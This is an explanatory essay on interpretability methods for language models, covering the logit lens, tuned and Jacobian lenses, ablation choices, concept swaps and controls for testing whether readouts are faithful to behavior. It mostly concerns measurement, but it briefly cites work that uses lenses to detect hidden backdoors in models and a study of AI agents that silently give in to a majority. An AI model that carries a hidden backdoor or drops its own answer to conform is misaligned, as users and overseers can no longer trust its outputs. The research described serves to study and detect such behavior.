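# Does projecting representations into logit space make interpretability findings more faithful to behavior?

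## Hidden states, logits and changes of basis

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To compute these probabilities, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, which people can't understand just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. A popular technique takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the network's final step, which converts hidden states into scores over words. This produces a ranked list of words, which may not show what the network was computing at that point.

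A finding of this kind is faithful to behavior if it predicts how the model's output changes when someone changes the represented content. A list of words can look sensible without predicting those changes.

### From a prompt to a probability

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer was "8".

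A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because studying it takes little compute, the vector has 768 numbers, the network has 12 layers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. *VASAE* (2026), an attempt to name directions inside models after vocabulary words, covers both GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which has vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

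From here on there is one vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a block called the MLP transforms each position separately. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the state after layer $\ell$ as a running sum, here slightly abbreviated:

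$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding of the token. At the final position of the example, $h_0$ amounts to little more than the word "is". Attention has to fetch what matters about legs and webs from earlier positions, and somewhere on the way the network has to arrive at the spider, a word that occurs neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

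After the last layer $L$, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then multiplies it:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per token. Each is the dot product of the token's row and the normalized vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "4", with logits of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A token's logit can therefore rise while its probability falls, if the other tokens' logits rise more.

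$W_U$ associates vectors with upcoming tokens rather than tokens already read. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding. At best, such a model learns which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack", so the unembedding matrix should not simply undo the embedding. GPT-2 small, however, uses the same matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

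### What a change of basis changes

We can picture an activation with 768 numbers as an arrow in a 768-dimensional space. The activation's coordinate along a direction measures how far the arrow extends that way. A basis is a set of directions whose multiples can be added to produce any activation in exactly one way.

A change of basis can simplify the description of an activation without changing what a later layer computes from it. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3, 4), and a later layer reads it by taking the dot product with (1, 2), which gives 3 + 8 = 11. In a new basis made of the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activation becomes (5, 0), since it lies entirely along the first direction. The reading vector becomes (2.2, 0.4), and the dot product is 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, which is again 11.

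In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to the residual stream of a trained model with 200 million parameters. They first gave the model a normalization step that does not depend on the basis, then multiplied the rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, barely changed from about 3.02 nats; starting the training from a different random seed made a much larger difference. Even so, the original coordinates do not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which one would not expect if training favored no particular directions. They suspect that the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, causes this. It seems to be a side effect, because models that they trained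 with rotations built in performed just as well.

A change of basis does not alter the model's behavior, so it cannot by itself be more or less faithful to that behavior. Faithfulness becomes a question when a researcher keeps only some of the directions and calls them important.

Projecting an activation into logit space does more than rotate it, because multiplying by $W_U$ stretches some directions and shrinks others. Two activations that lie far apart in the residual stream may therefore have nearly the same logits. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. The token directions also don't form a basis in the strict sense. GPT-2 small has 50,257 of them in a 768-dimensional space, so an activation can be written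 as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. "Output-aligned basis" is therefore a loose term for any set of directions chosen by their relation to the logits.

### Spread and disagreement as numbers

Variance explained is the share of the spread in activations across inputs that a set of directions accounts for. If activations have a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along the only other, the first direction explains 90%. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, the post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* collects the residual stream at all 12 layers for each of about 200 predictions. For a given prediction, a single direction explains roughly 88% of the variance across layers, and about 77% of the time the top word for that direction is the model's final prediction. This is weaker support for reading activations through the vocabulary than it may seem, because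 each layer's state contains the previous one as part of a sum, so one would expect a dominant direction among the twelve points anyway. The experiment also changes nothing inside the model.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. If $p$ gives two tokens 90% and 10% while $q$ gives them 50% each, it is about 0.37 nats; with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, it is about 0.51. Researchers use it to compare the token probabilities read from a middle layer with the model's final prediction, or to compare the model's predictions before and after they change an activation. A small value means that the readout agrees with the output in the first case, and that the change had little effect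 on the predictions in the second.

### Why researchers like scores over words

The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations. As a course page from the Bau Lab points out, every probe needs a set of labels fixed in advance, so it can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, need no labels for training, but afterwards somebody has to work out what each direction means. With the vocabulary, every direction comes with a word attached. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared four methods and found only one that needs no training data at all, namely the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to a middle layer.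 (The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first fit a map for each layer.)

Projecting onto the vocabulary also takes little compute. To name a feature, meaning a direction or a neuron that they treat as one unit, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most. Projecting the feature onto the vocabulary takes a single matrix multiplication, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Researchers can project at any layer, and *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) likens the readouts to print statements, the lines that programmers insert into code to see what a program holds at a given moment.

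The comparison is apt only up to a point, because a print statement shows the value of a variable whose role in the program is known. A word list shows which tokens an activation would favor if the unembedding came next, but after a middle layer, other layers come first. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies lenses to the detection of hidden backdoors in models, states that the logit lens assumes a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output.

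Even when the words are right, they cover only one side of a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that responds to sentences about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war in the output. The two sides make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but a researcher couldn't work out what the feature does from either one alone.

### Readable and used

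Suppose a readout shows "spider" whenever the prompt is about spiders. This is a correlation between the activation's content and the word. The claim that the model arrives at "8" because of what the readout shows is causal, and only an intervention can test it. Using directions from the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, left everything else unchanged and let the computation continue. The top answer changed from "8" to "6".

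*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, we can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism. It is harder still to establish what would have happened on one particular prompt.

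Researchers often blur these distinctions in print. Joshi and colleagues graded 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 99 of them, about 53%, used stronger causal language than the method supported. Typically the researchers had intervened on activations and then wrote that a component "performs" a task, or that they had found "the circuit" for it. In 23 of the 99 cases the gap was wider, as when researchers who had only used a probe wrote "encodes" instead of "is decodable from". A more lenient coding lowers the share to 47%. Language models did most of the grading and agreed with each other only moderately. The study assessed wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

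Information can be decodable from an activation without affecting the model's output, and the reverse can also happen. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision model to count shapes in simple images. They took the activation at one shape in an image with two shapes and transplanted it to the same shape in an image with only one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes recovered it with over 90% accuracy, but the transplant had no effect. This is partly because the classifier reads a separate summary token, which activations at the shapes can't affect after the last attention step. Probe accuracy doesn't measure whether the information can still reach that token.

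### Three questions in one

The question of whether logit space makes findings more faithful thus runs together three things that one can test separately.

One can test whether the projection predicts the output by comparing the readout with the model's final distribution, without changing the activations. The 77% in the GPT-2 experiment comes from a test of this kind.

Testing whether projection into logit space finds directions the model uses requires intervening on them, because a direction that predicts behavior well may not change it. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the features that predict a behavior are not those that steer it. The spider prompt shows the reverse case. A middle-layer readout of "spider" is a poor prediction of the next token, "8", but changing the representation behind it changes the answer.

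A direction may not cover everything that drives the behavior, since it can matter a great deal for one task while the same information reaches the output by another route in the next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never names, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. When they swapped in French for a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French, and it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in both kinds of task, at similar rates across eight passages. They applied the swap only at the question's tokens, so the continuation could have drawn on the untouched passage, but the same passage was available when the model answered "French".

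## Choosing a test of behavioral faithfulness

A lens is a fixed map from an activation to scores over the vocabulary. Suppose one ranks "spider" first at a middle layer. Researchers can compare the lens's scores with the model's final output, or count how often the lens ranks highly the intermediate concepts that the model has to compute. Neither test shows that the model uses "spider", so researchers also change the activation. They can erase a direction and measure how much the output changes, check whether the lens's scores and the model's output change in the same way, or swap one concept for another and check whether the model gives the answer that the new concept should produce.

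According to *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, we should also want evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts. No single test below establishes all of this.

### Comparing the readout with the output

Readout agreement is the cheapest test. The usual measure is the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

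$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p \parallel q_\ell)\right]$$

KL(model ‖ lens) mostly penalizes a lens for giving low probability to a token that the model gives high probability. If the model gives "8" a probability of 84% and the lens gives it 1%, that token contributes about 3.7 nats to the divergence. A simpler measure is the top-1 match, the share of positions at which the lens and the model rank the same token first. It ignores confidence, so if the model ranks "8" first, a lens that gives "8" 51% matches as well as one that gives it 99%.

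Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, also measure bias. They average the lens's and the model's output distributions separately over many texts, then take the KL divergence between the two averages. A large value means that the lens favors certain tokens regardless of the text. A small value is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a lens that ignored the activation and always returned the model's average distribution would have no bias.

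Scoring a lens by its agreement with the model's output can penalize it for correctly showing an intermediate step. On the spider prompt, a lens that outputs "8" scores better than one that outputs "spider", even at a layer where the model has not yet computed the number. A map trained for agreement can learn to output "8" at that layer because an activation that contains "spider" is good evidence that "8" will follow.

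For hidden steps like "spider", Gurnee and colleagues use pass@k, the fraction of known intermediate concepts that a lens recovers. They collect prompts whose intermediate concept has a single-token name and appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They pick one token position per prompt and count the concept as recovered if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens there at any layer. They then summarize the results as the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

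Counting a hit at any layer makes the test easier to pass. With 25 layers and $k = 10$, a concept has 250 chances to appear. A random word from a vocabulary of 100,000 would still rarely appear, but "insect" or "ant" might well appear on a prompt about webs and legs whether or not the model uses them. A fair baseline would therefore be the recovery rate for related words that are not the intermediate. Even a perfect score doesn't show that later layers use the concept.

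### Erasing a direction

To find out whether a direction matters, one can remove it from the activation and let the rest of the model run. Belrose and colleagues define the influence of a direction $v$ of length 1 on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\text{KL}\big(f(h) \parallel f(r(h, v))\big)\right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $r(h, v)$ is the activation after erasing $v$, and $f$ turns an activation into token probabilities. The definition is useful because $f$ can be either a lens or the remaining layers of the model. Belrose and colleagues look for the directions with the most influence on the lens, erase each of them in the model at every token position, and compare the two influences. If a direction strongly affects the lens but hardly affects the model, the lens is relying on something that the model does not use.

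Influence measures how much the output changes, but not what it changes to. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 80%, and "6" and "the" 10% each. Erasing one direction swaps the probabilities of "8" and "6", while erasing another swaps those of "8" and "the". The KL divergence is 1.46 nats in both cases. The first change is at least consistent with the model now representing a six-legged ant instead of a spider, whereas the second looks like damage. A large KL divergence alone therefore doesn't show that the erased direction carried the concept of a spider.

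Erasing one token's direction can also remove part of another's, because lens vectors, the directions that a lens assigns to tokens, are not perpendicular to one another. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "insect" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation is exactly the "insect" vector. Erasing the "spider" direction lowers the activation's coordinate along "insect" from 1 to 0.64. The output may change considerably, and a researcher who looked only at the KL divergence would attribute the change to "spider" when it came from weakening "insect".

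A small effect is also hard to interpret. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that a lens vector only approximates the direction in which the model stores a concept, so erasing the vector removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more of the vector can compensate, but it also shifts the activation further along the vector's erroneous component. According to the review, such errors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, so a lens accurate enough to show "spider" may still be too inaccurate to remove it. Anthropic requested the review, which includes a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

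### What to put in its place

A direction can't be simply absent from an activation, because the activation always has some coordinate along it, even if that coordinate is zero. Erasing $v$ means replacing the coordinate by some value $m$:

$$r(h, v) = h + (m - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the dot product. The types of ablation differ in their choice of $m$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared them on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced the outputs of whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than single directions, but the choice is the same. For each type they measured the loss, meaning how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the original ones.

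| Ablation | Replacement value | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of the loss under this type (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | 33.0% |
| Resampling | The value from another input, drawn at random | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | The value from a matched prompt, here with other names | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | 100% |

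Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation give different results, even though each substitutes a value that carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson attribute the difference to what they call spoofing, in which the new value removes the old information and also inserts false information that affects later layers.

Setting a coordinate to an abnormal value can create an effect that doesn't occur on ordinary text. Suppose the coordinate $m$ along some direction is always between 8 and 12 on ordinary text, with an average of 10, and a later neuron computes $\max(0, 5 - m)$. This neuron always outputs 0 on ordinary text. Zero ablation sets $m$ to 0, so the neuron outputs 5 and the model's predictions change. We would conclude that the direction matters, but the predictions changed because we activated a neuron that never fires on ordinary text. Mean ablation sets $m$ to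 10, so the neuron still outputs 0.

Replacing a coordinate with its mean can also insert an unrealistic value. If the coordinate is close to −1 for singular nouns and +1 for plural nouns, its mean is about 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Resampling avoids this by using the coordinate's value from another real input. But that value can be inconsistent with the rest of the activation, or make the model respond as if it had been given the other input.

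Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least, which Li and Janson find by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss. Resampling amounts to averaging the loss over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant is at least as good as either. However, optimal ablation requires a separate optimization for every component and task. Counterfactual ablation comes close to the same loss without optimization, but someone has to write a matched prompt for each prompt, and because the replacement depends on the input, it may leave useful information in place.

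Mean, resampling and optimal ablation all replace a coordinate with a value chosen using a set of inputs, so their results depend on that set. If every prompt in the set is about spiders, the average coordinate along the "spider" direction is close to its value on each prompt, and mean ablation removes almost nothing. The set has to include prompts about other animals for ablation to show that the model relies on the "spider" direction.

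This also makes results hard to compare across papers. Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation to measure influence, whereas Gurnee and colleagues set the activation's projection onto a lens vector to zero. A KL divergence of 0.5 from one procedure need not mean the same as 0.5 from the other.

### Comparing the lens's change with the model's

Besides ranking directions by importance, a lens can predict how changing an activation will change the model's output. The prediction is the difference between the lens's readouts before and after the change. Belrose and colleagues call this difference the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response, and measure how well the two align.

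Let $s_i$ be the change in the logarithm of token $i$'s probability in the lens's readout, and $r_i$ the same change in the model's output. The Aitchison similarity is

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability that the model gave token $i$ before the intervention, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are averages weighted by $w_i$. The similarity is a weighted correlation between the lens's changes and the model's. It runs from −1, when the changes go in opposite directions, to 1, when they are proportional. Without the weights, tens of thousands of tokens that the model would never produce would dominate the result.

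Suppose the vocabulary is just "8" and "6", and both the lens and the model begin with 80% on "8". After an intervention, the log-odds of "8" against "6" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) fall by 2 in the lens but by only 0.5 in the model. The similarity is 1 because both changes favor "6", but the lens overstates the effect by a factor of four. The probability of "8" drops to 35% in the lens, making "6" the top answer, but only to 71% in the model, where the answer remains "8".

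With two tokens, the similarity can only be 1 or −1, since only one difference can change. With a real vocabulary, it can take any value in between, and a high score is much less likely to occur by chance. It still doesn't measure size, because the denominator removes it.

The size of an effect therefore has to be measured separately. Li and Janson apply many interventions, record the average loss each causes in the lens's readout and in the model's output, and correlate the two lists. This magnitude correlation shows whether the interventions that cause larger losses in the readout also cause larger losses in the output. But it wouldn't reveal a lens that overstated every loss fourfold, because multiplying a list of numbers by four doesn't change its correlation with another list. Anyone using a lens to predict whether an answer will flip should also report the ratio between the change in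 the readout and the change in the output.

The choice of interventions also matters. To measure alignment, Belrose and colleagues resample the activation's coordinates along the ten directions that most influence the lens, one token position at a time. A good score means that the model responds as predicted when its activation changes along those ten directions. It doesn't measure how the model responds to changes that barely affect the lens.

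### Swapping one concept for another

The coordinate swap is the most specific of these tests, because the researcher has to name the new answer in advance. Gurnee and colleagues put the lens vectors of two tokens, say "spider" and "ant", side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. They then compute the activation's coordinates on these vectors and exchange them:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

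$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, finds the combination of the two vectors closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The dot products with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, which makes "ant" look almost as strong as "spider", but much of the 2.8 comes from the overlap between the vectors. The pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 3 and 1, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping these coordinates changes the activation to (2.8, 2.4, 5). The swap doesn't change the third number or anything else perpendicular to both vectors. A researcher can also multiply the change by a factor $\alpha$ to make the swap stronger.

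A swap succeeds if the model's top answer becomes the one that fits the new concept. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should give "6", and an intervention that only damaged the model would rarely produce that answer. But this top-1 criterion counts a swap as a failure even if it raises "6" from rank 500 to rank 2. A failed swap also doesn't show that the model ignores the concept, because exchanging the two coordinates changes nothing if they are equal and changes little if "spider" is only weakly present along its lens vector.

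A successful swap can also have other explanations. The vector for "ant" might overlap with the vector for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a subtler possibility, using the example of the capital of the country that makes champagne. "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, to which the model separately adds a direction for "capital city". Swapping "France" would then change the answer even if the model never used France as an intermediate step.

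To separate these possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concepts in some trials and the answers in others, at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should begin to work at the same depth. The intermediate swap began to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence against that explanation for their set of prompts as a whole, though not necessarily for each prompt. In the review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts.

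Another check is to apply the same swap to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. A vector that encoded only "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers.

A swap may also work indirectly, for example because later layers recompute the concept and write it elsewhere. Clamping can reveal this. The researcher records the coordinates on certain lens vectors during a normal run, then holds them at those values while intervening on another part of the activation. If the effect disappears, it depended on the clamped coordinates.

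### Controls

Almost any change to an activation has some effect. When Belrose and colleagues erased directions one by one at layer 18 of the small model Pythia 410M, even the least influential one changed the output by 0.002 bits. An effect therefore has to be compared with the effect of a change that should not matter, usually one along a random direction.

Random directions make a fair comparison only if erasing them changes the activation as much as erasing the direction being tested. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, erasing a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Erasing a lens vector chosen because it is strongly active will nearly always remove more. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) transplants part of one activation's orientation into another, and compares each swap with four random ones that rotate the activation by the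 same angle, change it by the same distance and leave it with the same length. It reports the effect as the result of the swap minus the average result of the four random ones.

*DV-Lens* (2026) applies the same idea to edits of a model's weights. It compares each edit with one of equal size in a random direction, applied to other columns of similar length. The original edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the random ones 3.1%. Each edit had only one random counterpart, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 3.1% would vary with other random draws.

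Even a random direction of matched size is a fairly weak control. The model's activations have probably never moved far in that direction, and later layers may largely ignore the change. In their experiments on how models describe experiences, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used size-matched directions from sparse autoencoders and from the model's own activations on unrelated text. If lens vectors have a larger effect than these directions, the reason is not just that lens vectors resemble real activations.

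The best way to test whether an effect is specific to one concept is to compare it with the effect of changing another token from the same category. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name something else of the same kind. When they suppressed the lens vector for the implied concept in the earlier of the layers they studied, the model named that concept by mistake more often. An equally large change that suppressed another concept from the category had a significantly smaller effect. A comparison with a random direction could not have ruled out that suppressing any country has the same effect.

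The last control is to test on prompts that were not used to choose the layers, the strength of the intervention or the number of directions. In one experiment, Li and Janson fitted the replacement values on 60% of the prompts and measured the effects on the other 40%. When Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts to see whether the model would report them, they tried a range of strengths and reported the best one for each type of vector. This makes every type look somewhat better than it probably would on new prompts, although it affects the comparison between types less.

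New prompts also have to be varied enough. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which studies Minerva-7B, intervenes on 25 prompts, 18 of which share one type of framing, so it limits its causal claims to prompts that presuppose something false. Its comparison of readouts also rests on few prompts. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens detected the concept on four prompts where the logit lens missed it, and the reverse never happened. If the two lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor the Jacobian lens one time in sixteen.

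## Reading intermediate layers with the output matrix unchanged

The logit lens is the simplest way to turn a middle layer's activation into scores over words. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. It takes the two steps that normally follow the last layer, normalization and multiplication by $W_U$, and applies them at an earlier layer $\ell$:

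$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The output matrix has the right dimensions for every layer because the residual stream has the same number of coordinates throughout the model. A single run of the model gives the readouts for all layers.

The model's actual logits also depend on what the remaining layers add:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

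where $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$. The logit lens sets all of these updates to zero, as Belrose and colleagues point out. In other words, it is a zero ablation of every remaining layer at once, and zero may be an unusual value for their sum. Suppose that "8" has the unembedding row (1, 0), "the" has the row (0, 1), and the later layers subtract 4 from the second coordinate on every text. If the state at a middle layer is (3, 5), the lens ranks "the" first, with a score of 5 against 3. The final state is (3, 1), so the model answers "8" (ignoring normalization). The lens would overstate "the" by 4 logits on every text, which multiplies its odds against "8" by about 55.

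### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The post applies the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense such as "Garland". Later layers give shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech, and then better ones. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first shows "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it shows "million" and then settles on a comma, which is the model's final prediction, although the abstract continues with "billion". The readouts therefore converge on the model's prediction even when it is wrong.

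By the middle layers, the token that the model eventually chose usually ranked high already. But the input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, and nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 mostly works "in predictive space", turning each input into a guess at once and then refining it. The evidence for this was weaker. A commenter objected that KL divergence isn't a distance, so a large jump away from the input on one plot need not mean that the model had discarded it. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, the jump was far smaller. The input token also often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000.

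One of the examples contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats its first three words. GPT-2 correctly predicts that "plasma" comes next, but under the lens the word ranks poorly until the very last layers. The model may retrieve the word only at the end, or it may retrieve it earlier and store it in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

### Why the shortcut works better in late layers

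As nostalgebraist notes, the lens's readouts from the middle layers would be meaningless if the model used a different basis at every layer. Residual connections make this unlikely, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the state in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one large one. For example, a single change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add 4 in total. Nostalgebraist admits that neither fact explains why the input seemed to disappear so abruptly.

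*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the residual stream, using ten math word problems. The size of the updates relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth, the logit lens begins to converge on the model's final distribution, both in KL divergence and in the overlap of the top five tokens. The lens leaves out the updates from later layers, which are already fairly small at that depth.

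Small updates can still affect the output. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the model, the other layers' computations and the predictions at later tokens changed little, but the prediction at the current token depended on these layers about as much as on earlier ones. Late layers seem to adjust the next-token probabilities rather than compute intermediate results for later use. A late readout therefore predicts the output well, but it may come after the steps a researcher wants to see.

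### Readouts that look like noise

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and extracted little of use. A variant that keeps the model's last layer and sets only the layers before it to zero helped somewhat. Belrose and colleagues show that when GPT-Neo-2.7B processes the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens's predictions are uninterpretable before layer 21 of 32. They also report poor readouts for BLOOM and OPT 125M, both released after 2020.

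Running the lens on such a model today will probably produce unrelated word fragments. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorts the lens's top tokens by frequency in text and finds that most of those in early layers are outside the 1,000 most common. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top 1,000, so picking tokens at random would give much the same result. Rare words in an early layer are therefore not evidence that the model is processing something unusual.

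The cause can also be a mistake in the code. After the last layer, the logit lens has to reproduce the model's own logits, so anyone can check for such mistakes by comparing the two. An earlier version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which looks for correct answers in the activations behind wrong ones, applied the final normalization twice. On five Qwen3 models, the lens's top token after the last layer matched the model's own in at most 34% of cases, and in almost none for one model. With the corrected code, the tokens matched in 98% to 100% of cases, and exact ties accounted for the remaining mismatches.

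### Readouts that look sensible

The lens can also return a plausible but misleading token, which is harder to notice than noise. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers the top token was often the input token itself. If "France" is the top token in layer after layer at the word "France", the lens may just be returning the input word, so the result doesn't show that the model is representing the country for use in a later step. It is safer to read the activation at a different token, such as the last word of a question that never names the country.

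A lens can also favor the same tokens on every text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Averaged on a logarithmic scale over the tokens the model predicts, the lens assigns them only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of their usual probability. By the same measure, Pythia 160M differs from the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. A bias this large also undermines the idea that the model gradually revises its prediction from layer to layer, because much of the change is the same for every text.

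In practice, the favored words turn up on unrelated prompts. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, corrects for this with a control entity. The study looks for the entity that connects the two steps of a question. For example, if a question asks for the capital of the country a dish comes from, the connecting entity is that country. The study counts a hit if the entity's name is among the top 100 tokens, then subtracts the hit rate for the control entity. Part of the bias remains if the lens favors "France" on all texts and the control is a country that it rarely ranks highly.

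Researchers can create a similar problem by looking only at the tokens they expect. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tests language models as fake news detectors that must answer "A" or "B". In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word, so the study also reports the probabilities of the two letters rescaled to sum to one. If the lens gives "A" 0.02% and "B" 0.01%, the rescaled values are 67% and 33%, which looks like a moderate preference even though the lens assigns almost no probability to either answer. The study relies on the upper layers, where the letters do appear.

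### Outliers and drift

Some coordinates of the residual stream vary far more than the rest, but only at certain layers. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two such outliers, which appear at layer 4 and then dominate the covariance matrix of the activations.

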